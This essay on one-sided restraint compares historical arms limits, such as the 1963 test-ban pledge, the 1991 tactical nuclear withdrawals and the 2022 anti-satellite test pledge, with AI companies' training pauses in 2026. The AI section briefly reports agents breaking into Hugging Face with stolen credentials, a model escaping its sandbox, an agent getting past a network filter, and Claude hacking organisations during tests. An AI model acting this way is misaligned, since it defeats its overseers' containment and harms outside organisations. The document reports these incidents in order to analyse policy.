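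The designer also knows where the discriminator should end up. Pulling the generator towards its balance point would work equally well in the simple equations, but the designer would need to know what the real data look like. A government that limits its own weapons has a similar problem, since it has to choose a level without knowing where the competition would settle.

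## The historical record: one-sided arms limits and the answers they received

In five examples from 1963 to 2022, a government capped its own weapons or tests before any rival had agreed to do the same. Four of these caps were American and one was Soviet. The rivals' responses ranged from a treaty within weeks to a secret build-up.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

In a speech on 10 June 1963, published as *American University Commencement*, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He made no promise about testing underground.

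The United States kept every weapon it had and continued preparing to test in the atmosphere. According to a document list from the State Department's Office of the Historian, officials met eight days after the speech and made decisions about overseas atmospheric tests and improvements to a test base in the Pacific. These preparations limited what the Soviet Union could gain by suddenly resuming tests first.

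Kennedy's pledge was one-sided mainly in its timing. He made it first, without asking for a signed agreement, but it would have lapsed if another country had tested. It also interrupted very little testing, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both finished their latest atmospheric test series by the end of 1962.

Soviet leaders could check Kennedy's word for themselves, because an explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can detect far away. Underground explosions were much harder to identify because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. On 21 June, Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had a test site.

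On 25 July, 45 days after the speech, American, British and Soviet negotiators initialled a treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water (Ploughshares, *JFK’s Historic Plea for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament*). Speaking to the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, the next day, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, praised Kennedy's speech (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*).

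But the pledge can't explain why the talks took place, since Kennedy announced them in the same speech. Both governments also had other reasons to want a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war eight months before, and people in many countries were alarmed about radioactive fallout. The pledge may have helped by removing the risk that an American test would wreck the talks. It also followed the order Osgood had recommended in GRIT, starting with a public announcement and a small concession. One case can't show how much this approach contributed to the result.

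Even this mild cap met resistance at home. One American newspaper called the speech an "appeasement cue", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The treaty moved testing underground, where each side went on to explode several hundred devices.

### The withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range weapons meant for the battlefield, such as artillery shells and mines. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. Under normal circumstances, its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons. Bush hoped Moscow would follow, but he didn't make the cuts conditional on it.

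The United States kept its nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe and reserved the right to redeploy the naval weapons in a crisis. It also kept its long-range missiles, so after the cut it still had far more weapons than it needed to be able to retaliate.

Neither side could count the other's tactical weapons. The Arms Control Association, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, reports that the United States had nearly 5,000 deployed overseas, while estimates of the Soviet stock ranged from 12,000 to almost 21,700. The gap between the low and high Soviet estimates was nearly twice the size of the American deployment overseas.

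Bush asked for no inspections, which made the cut easier for the navy to accept. The navy had long resisted negotiated limits on cruise missiles because Soviet inspectors would have had to search American submarines. A senior officer explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Why the Pentagon Isn’t Blasting Defense Cuts* that the navy didn't object to removing the weapons without verification. The one-sided limit avoided the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections reveal too much.

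The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, answered on 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech. He promised to eliminate all nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to take tactical weapons off surface ships and multipurpose submarines. In *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), the CIA estimated that these steps would destroy almost 75% of the Soviet Union's tactical warheads, but doubted that Gorbachev could carry them out.

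Gorbachev went further than Bush had asked. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that the reply also included a one-year halt to nuclear tests and a cut of 700,000 troops over five years. Gorbachev also promised to take 503 long-range missiles off alert, but some had already been deactivated, according to an American intelligence assessment reproduced in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev’s Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*.

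The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying the weapons in 2003. Its tactical stock had fallen below 1,000 by the mid-1990s. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned all the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, took over Gorbachev's pledges in January 1992 and added to them. The table compares the pledges with what a Russian general claimed in 2007.

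| Type of tactical weapon | Pledge, 1991–92 | Russian claim, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Eliminate all | Russia had committed itself to removing all of them (no figure) |
| Air and missile defence | Eliminate half the warheads | Cut by 60% |
| Air force | Halve the stock | Cut by 50% |
| Navy | Eliminate a third | Cut by 30% on nuclear submarines |

Outsiders have never been able to verify these claims. The pledges, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls "reciprocal unilateral commitments", had no legal force and included no means of checking. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not said publicly what had happened to its nuclear artillery shells, mines, air defence warheads or naval aircraft weapons. It did not repeat the complaint in its 2017 compliance report.

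Later estimates suggest that most of the weapons are gone. If the Soviet Union had 12,000 to 21,700 tactical warheads, a 75% cut would have left 3,000 to 5,400. In 2026 the US military put the Russian stock at up to 2,000, in a statement quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate of 1,477. But these totals don't show how many warheads Russia destroyed because of the pledge and how many it would have retired anyway as they aged.

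Gorbachev's reply to Bush's initiatives is the most impressive answer to a one-sided limit in modern history, but it came at an unusual moment. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments feared losing control of warheads scattered across its republics. After the failed coup of August 1991, Gorbachev also needed to show that he was still in charge, which the CIA thought helped to explain the speed and scope of his reply. Bush's initiatives also took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier (National Security Archive, 2016), so Bush was asking him to do something he already wanted to do.

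Russia took no further steps toward restraint once its interests changed. It now rejects any negotiated limit on these weapons and says it needs them to offset the stronger conventional forces of the United States and its allies. But it doesn't seem to have rebuilt the old arsenal. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 report in which the State Department found no sign of a large increase in the number of warheads assigned to these roles.

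### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stock. He extended the decision to toxins (poisons made by living things) three months later. The United States kept its chemical weapons, its nuclear arsenal and its research on vaccines and other defences.

The Soviet Union couldn't easily confirm the announcement. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a country can rebuild a small stock in months. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were hiding their programme.

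The Soviet Union publicly answered in kind by joining the United States and Britain in the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. From 1973, it secretly expanded its programme behind an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit that the programme existed until 1992.

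The Soviet Union broke the treaty, but it may not have done so to exploit American restraint. If its leaders believed that the United States was still making biological weapons, they were reacting to an imagined threat, and proof that the American programme had ended might have reassured them. They also had reasons unconnected with the United States. The Soviet programme was decades old, and genetic engineering had just given its scientists new possibilities and a strong argument for funding. If those reasons mattered most, even perfect proof would have changed little. The surviving accounts support both explanations, and nobody knows how large the Soviet programme would have become if the American one had continued.

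The United States lost little by its restraint. It could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and it did not regard biological weapons as a reliable substitute, since their effects depend on the weather and take days to appear. *Biological warfare*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that secret American field trials had nonetheless shown that the weapons could kill on a massive scale. It suggests that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries otherwise, so that they wouldn't acquire a cheap rival to the atomic bomb. He was also under heavy criticism for the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

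The cap ended the risk of an accident or theft at American weapons plants, but the risk remained at Soviet plants, as the deaths in Sverdlovsk showed.

### The Soviet nuclear test moratorium

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests. It kept its arsenal, test sites and weapons laboratories, so the moratorium limited how fast it could improve its weapons but not how many it could have. Gorbachev defended the moratorium by arguing that weapons can't be upgraded without tests (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*).

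The American government could monitor the moratorium closely because seismometers detect underground explosions of any significant size. In 1986 the Soviet Union even let a private group of American scientists install some near Semipalatinsk. The moratorium was therefore much easier to verify than limits on biological weapons.

The United States went on testing anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t* reported that a White House spokesman called nuclear weapons an important part of American deterrence for the foreseeable future. The State Department said a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies. American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had stopped only after completing the tests it needed.

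In March 1986 Gorbachev tried to put pressure on the United States by saying that the moratorium would last until the next American test. The United States tested on 22 March and again on 10 April, and the Soviet government then said it was no longer bound by its commitment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to Resume A-Tests in Wake of U.S. Blasts*. But it didn't test, and in August it extended the moratorium to the end of the year. The United States had learned that it could test without the Soviet Union resuming its own tests, a situation Osgood wanted to avoid by having the first side retaliate when exploited.

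Opposition grew inside the Soviet Union. Gorbachev acknowledged on television that citizens had written in "justified" alarm about the risk, according to a document in the Reagan Library. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported diplomats as saying that the military was pressing him to resume because it thought it was falling behind.

On 8 December 1986, five senior officials asked the Communist Party's Central Committee for permission to start testing again. In their secret paper, Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986) proposed to announce that Soviet tests would resume after the first American explosion of 1987. The text, published by the Wilson Center (1986), gives their reasons. The moratorium had been very important politically, but the United States had carried out 23 tests while it lasted, about one every three weeks. Holding back any longer might harm Soviet security and would also have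 political costs. (A public statement ten days later gave the number as 24, including four that the United States had not announced, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. A test between the two dates may account for the difference.)

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, after a moratorium of almost 19 months. Its officials had gained diplomatic credit from the moratorium but no change in American testing.

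The Reagan administration refused because it wanted to develop new weapons and saw no benefit in a ban, whether one-sided or mutual, so its refusal doesn't show that one-sided limits never work. Gorbachev halted testing again in October 1991, as part of his reply to Bush. This time the United States stopped too, carrying out its last test in September 1992 after Congress had voted for a halt. The capability and the two rivals were much the same as before, but the Cold War was over and the United States no longer felt it needed so many new warheads.

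### The pledge against destroying satellites in tests

On 18 April 2022, the United States committed not to carry out destructive tests of missiles that fly straight up from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to smash a satellite. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) cites a count of 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968, which left more than 6,300 pieces of debris. China's 2007 test alone created over 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

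The pledge is narrow. As the Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out, it still allows the United States to develop such missiles and test them against simulated targets. It also doesn't cover jamming a satellite's signals or blinding its sensors.

Rivals can easily see whether the United States keeps its commitment, because radars in many countries would track the debris from a destroyed satellite. American officials called the commitment verifiable and invited other states to make the same one.

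Canada joined the US pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) missile tests in May 2022, followed by New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The 27 members of the European Union made the same commitment together in August 2023, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* (2023). That brought the total to at least 33 states, including the United States.

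Almost all of these states renounced a capability they had never had. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites in tests. Data Center Dynamics reported that Russia and China had not joined by October 2022. As of 2026, neither they nor India appears to have done so. In December 2022, the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the commitment, with Russia and China voting against and India abstaining.

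A few years without a destructive test would not show that the pledge was restraining anyone. Sixteen tests in 54 years is one every three or four years. If tests came at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none between the pledge and the end of 2025 would be about one in three, even if the pledge had no effect.

Russia and China had a reason to refuse even if they trusted the United States, because the American armed forces depend heavily on satellites and the ability to destroy satellites is therefore worth more to America's rivals than to America. Both governments also said they wanted a broader treaty against weapons in space, which would constrain the United States more than a test ban would. The support from other states may still matter, since a country that tests in future will offend more governments than it would have before 2022, but this is pressure from third parties rather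 than a response from a rival.

### Measuring reciprocity over four decades

Five cases are too few to say how often rivals return restraint, so political scientists have looked for patterns in long records of how states treat each other. They go through news reports and score each act by one government towards another from very hostile to very friendly. Adding up the scores by month or quarter shows how friendly each state was towards the other over time.

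In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, Goldstein and Freeman (1991) compare three explanations of such records. Under bureaucratic routine, a government mostly keeps doing what it did last month, whatever its rival does. Under reciprocity, it answers friendliness with friendliness and hostility with hostility. Under rational expectations, it responds to what it expects its rival to do, so it may move first.

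Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each state's behaviour from its own recent past and the recent past of the others. Suppose A's score this month tends to be 0.6 times its own score last month plus 0.2 times B's. The 0.6 measures routine and the 0.2 measures reciprocity. If B becomes 10 points friendlier and stays that way, A becomes 2 points friendlier the next month. Because A's score also depends on its own previous score, the effect grows until A is 5 points friendlier, since 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. If the coefficient on B's score were zero, A would not respond to B.

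Goldstein and Freeman criticise earlier studies for errors in measurement and model design, and for mostly leaving out China, to which both the United States and the Soviet Union may have been responding.

*Three-Way Street*, which covers 1948 to 1989, reports that reciprocity existed among the United States, the Soviet Union and China and was effective. It notes that game theory, psychology and statistical research had all led people to recommend the same strategy, in which a state offers cooperation and then responds to what it gets back.

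This is encouraging but indirect evidence for one-sided limits. The scores mix official visits, trade deals, speeches and threats with military acts, and only a tiny share of the events are caps on weapons. A government gives up nothing by answering a friendly speech with another. Smith's survey of the Richardson models found much weaker evidence of steady reactions in military spending itself, so rivals may match each other's statements more readily than each other's decisions about weapons.

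The timing of the responses can also mislead. Even if one state's behaviour regularly predicts another's, both may be reacting to something outside the data, such as a crisis that frightened them both. If B expects A's cap and adjusts before it takes effect, the response may not show up in the statistics.

### States give up what they value least

When governments cap their own arms, they tend to give up weapons they can easily do without, and the four American examples fit this pattern well.

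By 1963, the United States could continue most of its weapons development underground. By September 1991, Germany had reunified and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so short-range weapons in western Germany could reach mostly friendly territory. Some of Bush's senior officials already saw little value in tactical nuclear weapons. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had argued for a ban on ship-launched cruise missiles since the mid-1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*.

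The United States gave up even less with its anti-satellite pledge. *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022), published by SatNews, says the pledge formalised a policy that had been implicit since 2008. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States had never stated an intention to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile after the Cold War. The tests themselves were also of little value, as the title of the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* indicates.

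When states limit only weapons they no longer value, one-sided restraint can look more effective than it is, because their rivals have often stopped valuing those weapons too. Suppose rivals scrap 60% of the weapon types that both sides find nearly useless and 10% of those that both sides prize, regardless of what the other side does. If states cap only the nearly useless types, rivals will appear to reciprocate 60% of the caps. A historian who compared that with the 10% for the prized types, which nobody had capped, would conclude that restraint made disarmament six times as likely, though in this example it had no effect.

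The bias can also make rivals seem less responsive to restraint than they are. Giving up a nearly useless weapon removes little of what the rival fears, and it's a weak signal of good intentions because an ambitious state would give it up too. A rival that ignores such a cap might have responded to a cap on a more useful weapon. Russia and China's indifference to the anti-satellite pledge is therefore little evidence of how they would react if the United States gave up something they worried about.

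Selection also hides how dangerous unreciprocated restraint can be. The United States came to little harm when it gave up biological weapons and the Soviet Union secretly built them, because the American nuclear deterrent didn't depend on them. It could have been in serious trouble if it had given up its missile submarines and the Soviet Union had responded the same way.

The answers depended heavily on what the rival already wanted. Khrushchev had reasons of his own to sign a test ban, and Gorbachev had proposed cuts in tactical weapons before Bush did. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing, and Soviet biologists wanted to continue their research. Making a cap easy to check didn't change this. The United States ignored the Soviet test moratorium even though it could easily monitor it. The tactical weapons cuts went ahead although nobody could verify them.

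Caps on capabilities that a military badly wants are rare, and they tend not to last. The Soviet test moratorium held for less than 19 months. American restraint on missile accuracy was never complete and lasted about four years. In both cases the rival's programme continued, and officials at home cited this as a reason to end the restraint. The record therefore contains very little evidence of how a rival would respond if a state kept such a cap for a decade.

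## Observation: AI companies that held back on their own in 2026

The AI companies that held back on their own in 2026 mostly did so for weeks, whereas governments kept their one-sided arms limits for months or years. The companies often held back after one of their own systems had done something alarming, and they went on selling the models they already had.

The companies had also begun to promise less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory achieves much less than a pause its rivals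 join. The race-or-pause models give the new policy some support, because in them a clear leader has more reason to pause alone than a company level with its rivals.

### What each company held back

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long | What stayed outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | About two months, until it released a similar model | Development of similar models |
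| August | OpenAI | Some training before release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | The launch of GPT-6 Astra |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Other training |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | Less capable models |
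| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Models already released |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Models already trained |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Models already released |

In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, recounts both decisions. It also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thought that the delay in releasing Mythos had probably cost the company a large part of its lead, which he put at several months.

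OpenAI's pauses began after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, for two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Six days later it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship.

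Anthropic said in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused external cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, the riskier environments in which its models practise tasks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during such cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got past a network filter during a training run on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. News came on 28 September that the company was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour.

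Between these two pauses, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Employees of AI companies had been asking for a joint slowdown since the summer, and he took up the name of their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company admits outside evaluators, who get the same access as employees and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
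2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, a one-sided step that doesn't cap capability. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes.

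### The announcements of 30 November

Amodei (2026) announced the clearest one-sided cap of the year in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had put off its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

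The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* lists further limits. Anthropic had postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models. This wait, which does not apply to safety research, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

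The delay applies only to the pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier Claude model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that it doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells. Those included Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful yet, which it had released on 9 November, although only vetted organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic could also keep refining models it had already pre-trained. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company would have been using its computers for refinement at that point in its normal cycle anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause announced this publicly.

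Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed companies could do so safely.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their two principles. The first is that the limits should change over time, because people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards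 are adequate before they pass each capability threshold. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

In this post, OpenAI proposed a mutual limit and did not announce a new pause. It complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". The one step it took alone was to publish its own record on the measure it wants everyone to use.

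### A yardstick for a shared limit

That measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who accepted that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

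Models cut text into pieces of different lengths, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose two equally good models each need 1,000 bits to encode the same passage. A model that cuts the passage into 500 pieces needs 2 bits per piece, which gives a perplexity of 2² = 4. A model that cuts it into 400 longer pieces needs 2.5 bits per piece, which gives a perplexity of about 5.7. Companies would therefore have to agree on a common unit and a common set of test passages before they could set a threshold.

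Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after pre-training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, despite being far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A perplexity limit would have allowed nearly all of that progress. It would be more restrictive now, because pre-training is improving quickly again. OpenAI's figures show a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to the next internal model, so the pauses of August and September did not stop progress in pre-training for long, if at all.

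### What rivals did next

A rival can match a cap, ignore it or exploit it by speeding up. The theory predicts matching if the companies' efforts are strategic complements and exploitation if they are substitutes.

| Act of restraint | What others did afterwards | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (announced 18 August) | Anthropic reports a pause of its own on 31 August | Possible matching |
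| Anthropic admits outside evaluators (12 September) | OpenAI promises the same, and Google, Meta and xAI sign a voluntary accord with similar steps | Matching, though of oversight and not of capability |
| OpenAI pauses its top models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | Google releases four Gemini 4 models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic releases its most powerful models | Indifference |
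| Anthropic delays pre-training (disclosed in late October) | Moonshot and Google continue to release models, and OpenAI proposes shared limits | Too early to judge |

Google is the clearest case of indifference to OpenAI's pause, at least in its releases. Freedom Bunker reports that Google rolled out its four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them leads a ranking of AI coding agents. Google didn't hold back a finished product, but it can't have built the first Gemini 4 model in response to the pause, because training starts months before release and Google announced that model on 30 September, within days of the pause. The releases are very limited evidence of whether Google changed the size or speed of its next training run, which is where a response to a pause in training would appear first.

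Chinese releases are even harder to interpret. Freedom Bunker says that Chinese laboratories published a new flagship model nearly every month in 2026. At that rate, almost any six-week window will include at least one release, whether or not an American company has paused. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November and scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. To show that Moonshot exploited the pause, an observer would need evidence that it trained the model faster, or with more computing power, than it would have if OpenAI had carried on.

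Meta and xAI responded mostly in words. According to Freedom Bunker, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the laboratories to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. ETV Bharat reported in September that he also said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta therefore held back too, while rejecting the call for a joint slowdown. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". The post required no restraint from xAI, and it doesn't show what the company did with its training runs.

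Nothing in this sequence clearly shows a rival speeding up because another company had paused. The closest case is Anthropic's launch on 9 November, six weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, which released Anthropic's strongest models while OpenAI's remained unreleased. But Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases was essential to staying at the frontier, so it would probably have launched them anyway.

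### Other reasons to hold back

The apparent matching has other explanations. KTVU lists incidents from July to September, including break-ins by systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Two companies frightened by similar accidents may pause within weeks of each other even if neither is watching the other. Anthropic's August pause followed its own disclosure about Claude. The company reported the pause only on 31 August, so it may have begun before OpenAI announced anything.

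On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already discussed a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting. Former researchers had been issuing public warnings, and employees had resigned. This order of events also counts against the idea that Altman simply followed Amodei's lead.

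Siddiqui also describes a commercial pressure. GPT-6 Astra was so heavily used that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power for existing ones. A company that is short of computing power loses less by pausing a training run, because it can use the freed capacity to serve customers. In Gan's simulation, a leader that used all its computing power to serve customers during a one-sided pause made the world only slightly safer.

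Anthropic went public on 19 November, having disclosed in its prospectus in late October that it had postponed pre-training a frontier model by more than a month. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. Investors had known about most of the delay for weeks, so it can't explain much of the rise, but it evidently didn't frighten them either. If a cap does little to put off a company's investors, rivals learn less from it about how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

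Politics gave companies reasons both for and against restraint. President Trump had dismissed the September proposals, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". But Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, and the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* presents Amodei's legislative principles as part of Anthropic's preparation for that. A company that expects regulation has a reason to adopt some of the likely rules early and help shape the rest.

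### Whether restraint spreads by example

Amodei believes that one company's responsible practices spread to its rivals, and calls the process a "race to the top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. A company needn't be the leader for this to work, though he thinks being the leader helps.

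The commitment to outside evaluators is the best evidence for Amodei's view. Anthropic made it alone, Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and within three weeks six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated similar steps. The research organisation METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. OpenAI's publication of its perplexity figures may be another example. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had, and such comparisons would make a race to the top work.

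These are all forms of openness, which companies can copy without giving up any capability. The openness is also limited, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. States have likewise been most willing to give up the weapons they valued least. No company is known to have delayed a training run because a rival had delayed one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects to the strategy itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic builds ever stronger models to gain influence, and so encourages others both to be more responsible and to race harder. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, which would make this a bad trade. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The recruits' stories may also mislead, because candidates who want to fit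 in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for.

### Whether restraint hands over the lead

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead. These shares overstate the loss if the follower depends on copying the leader, or if Anthropic can make up time in later stages of training.

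Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a worried company might still refuse to stop. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping would lower the chance to 60%, so it would make sense only if Anthropic's example made the rival careful enough to raise that chance above 80%. The argument is sound, but every company can believe that it is the careful one, and then nobody stops. It also concerns leaving the race, and a company that delays a model by six weeks is still in it.

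People disagree about how much China gains from an American delay. Dearnaley thinks that Chinese companies have started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder for them to train models on the outputs of American ones. If so, the American companies can wait longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score is evidence against his view, although one index covers only some abilities and the American companies reportedly have much stronger models that they haven't released. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States can slow China down in other ways, such as export controls on chips, and that it has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

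Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that a slightly better model doesn't lead to military domination without factories, energy, engineers and allies. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If he is right, a company or country that loses a few months by holding back gives up much less than a decisive strategic advantage.

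### Whether pauses this short change anything

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. The six-week delay is about 12% of one year, so it doesn't meet his own standard.

The pace of development makes the delay look smaller still. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. Anthropic has stopped only one kind of work on one model, but even if it stopped all work for six weeks and kept up the doubled pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would make as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks.

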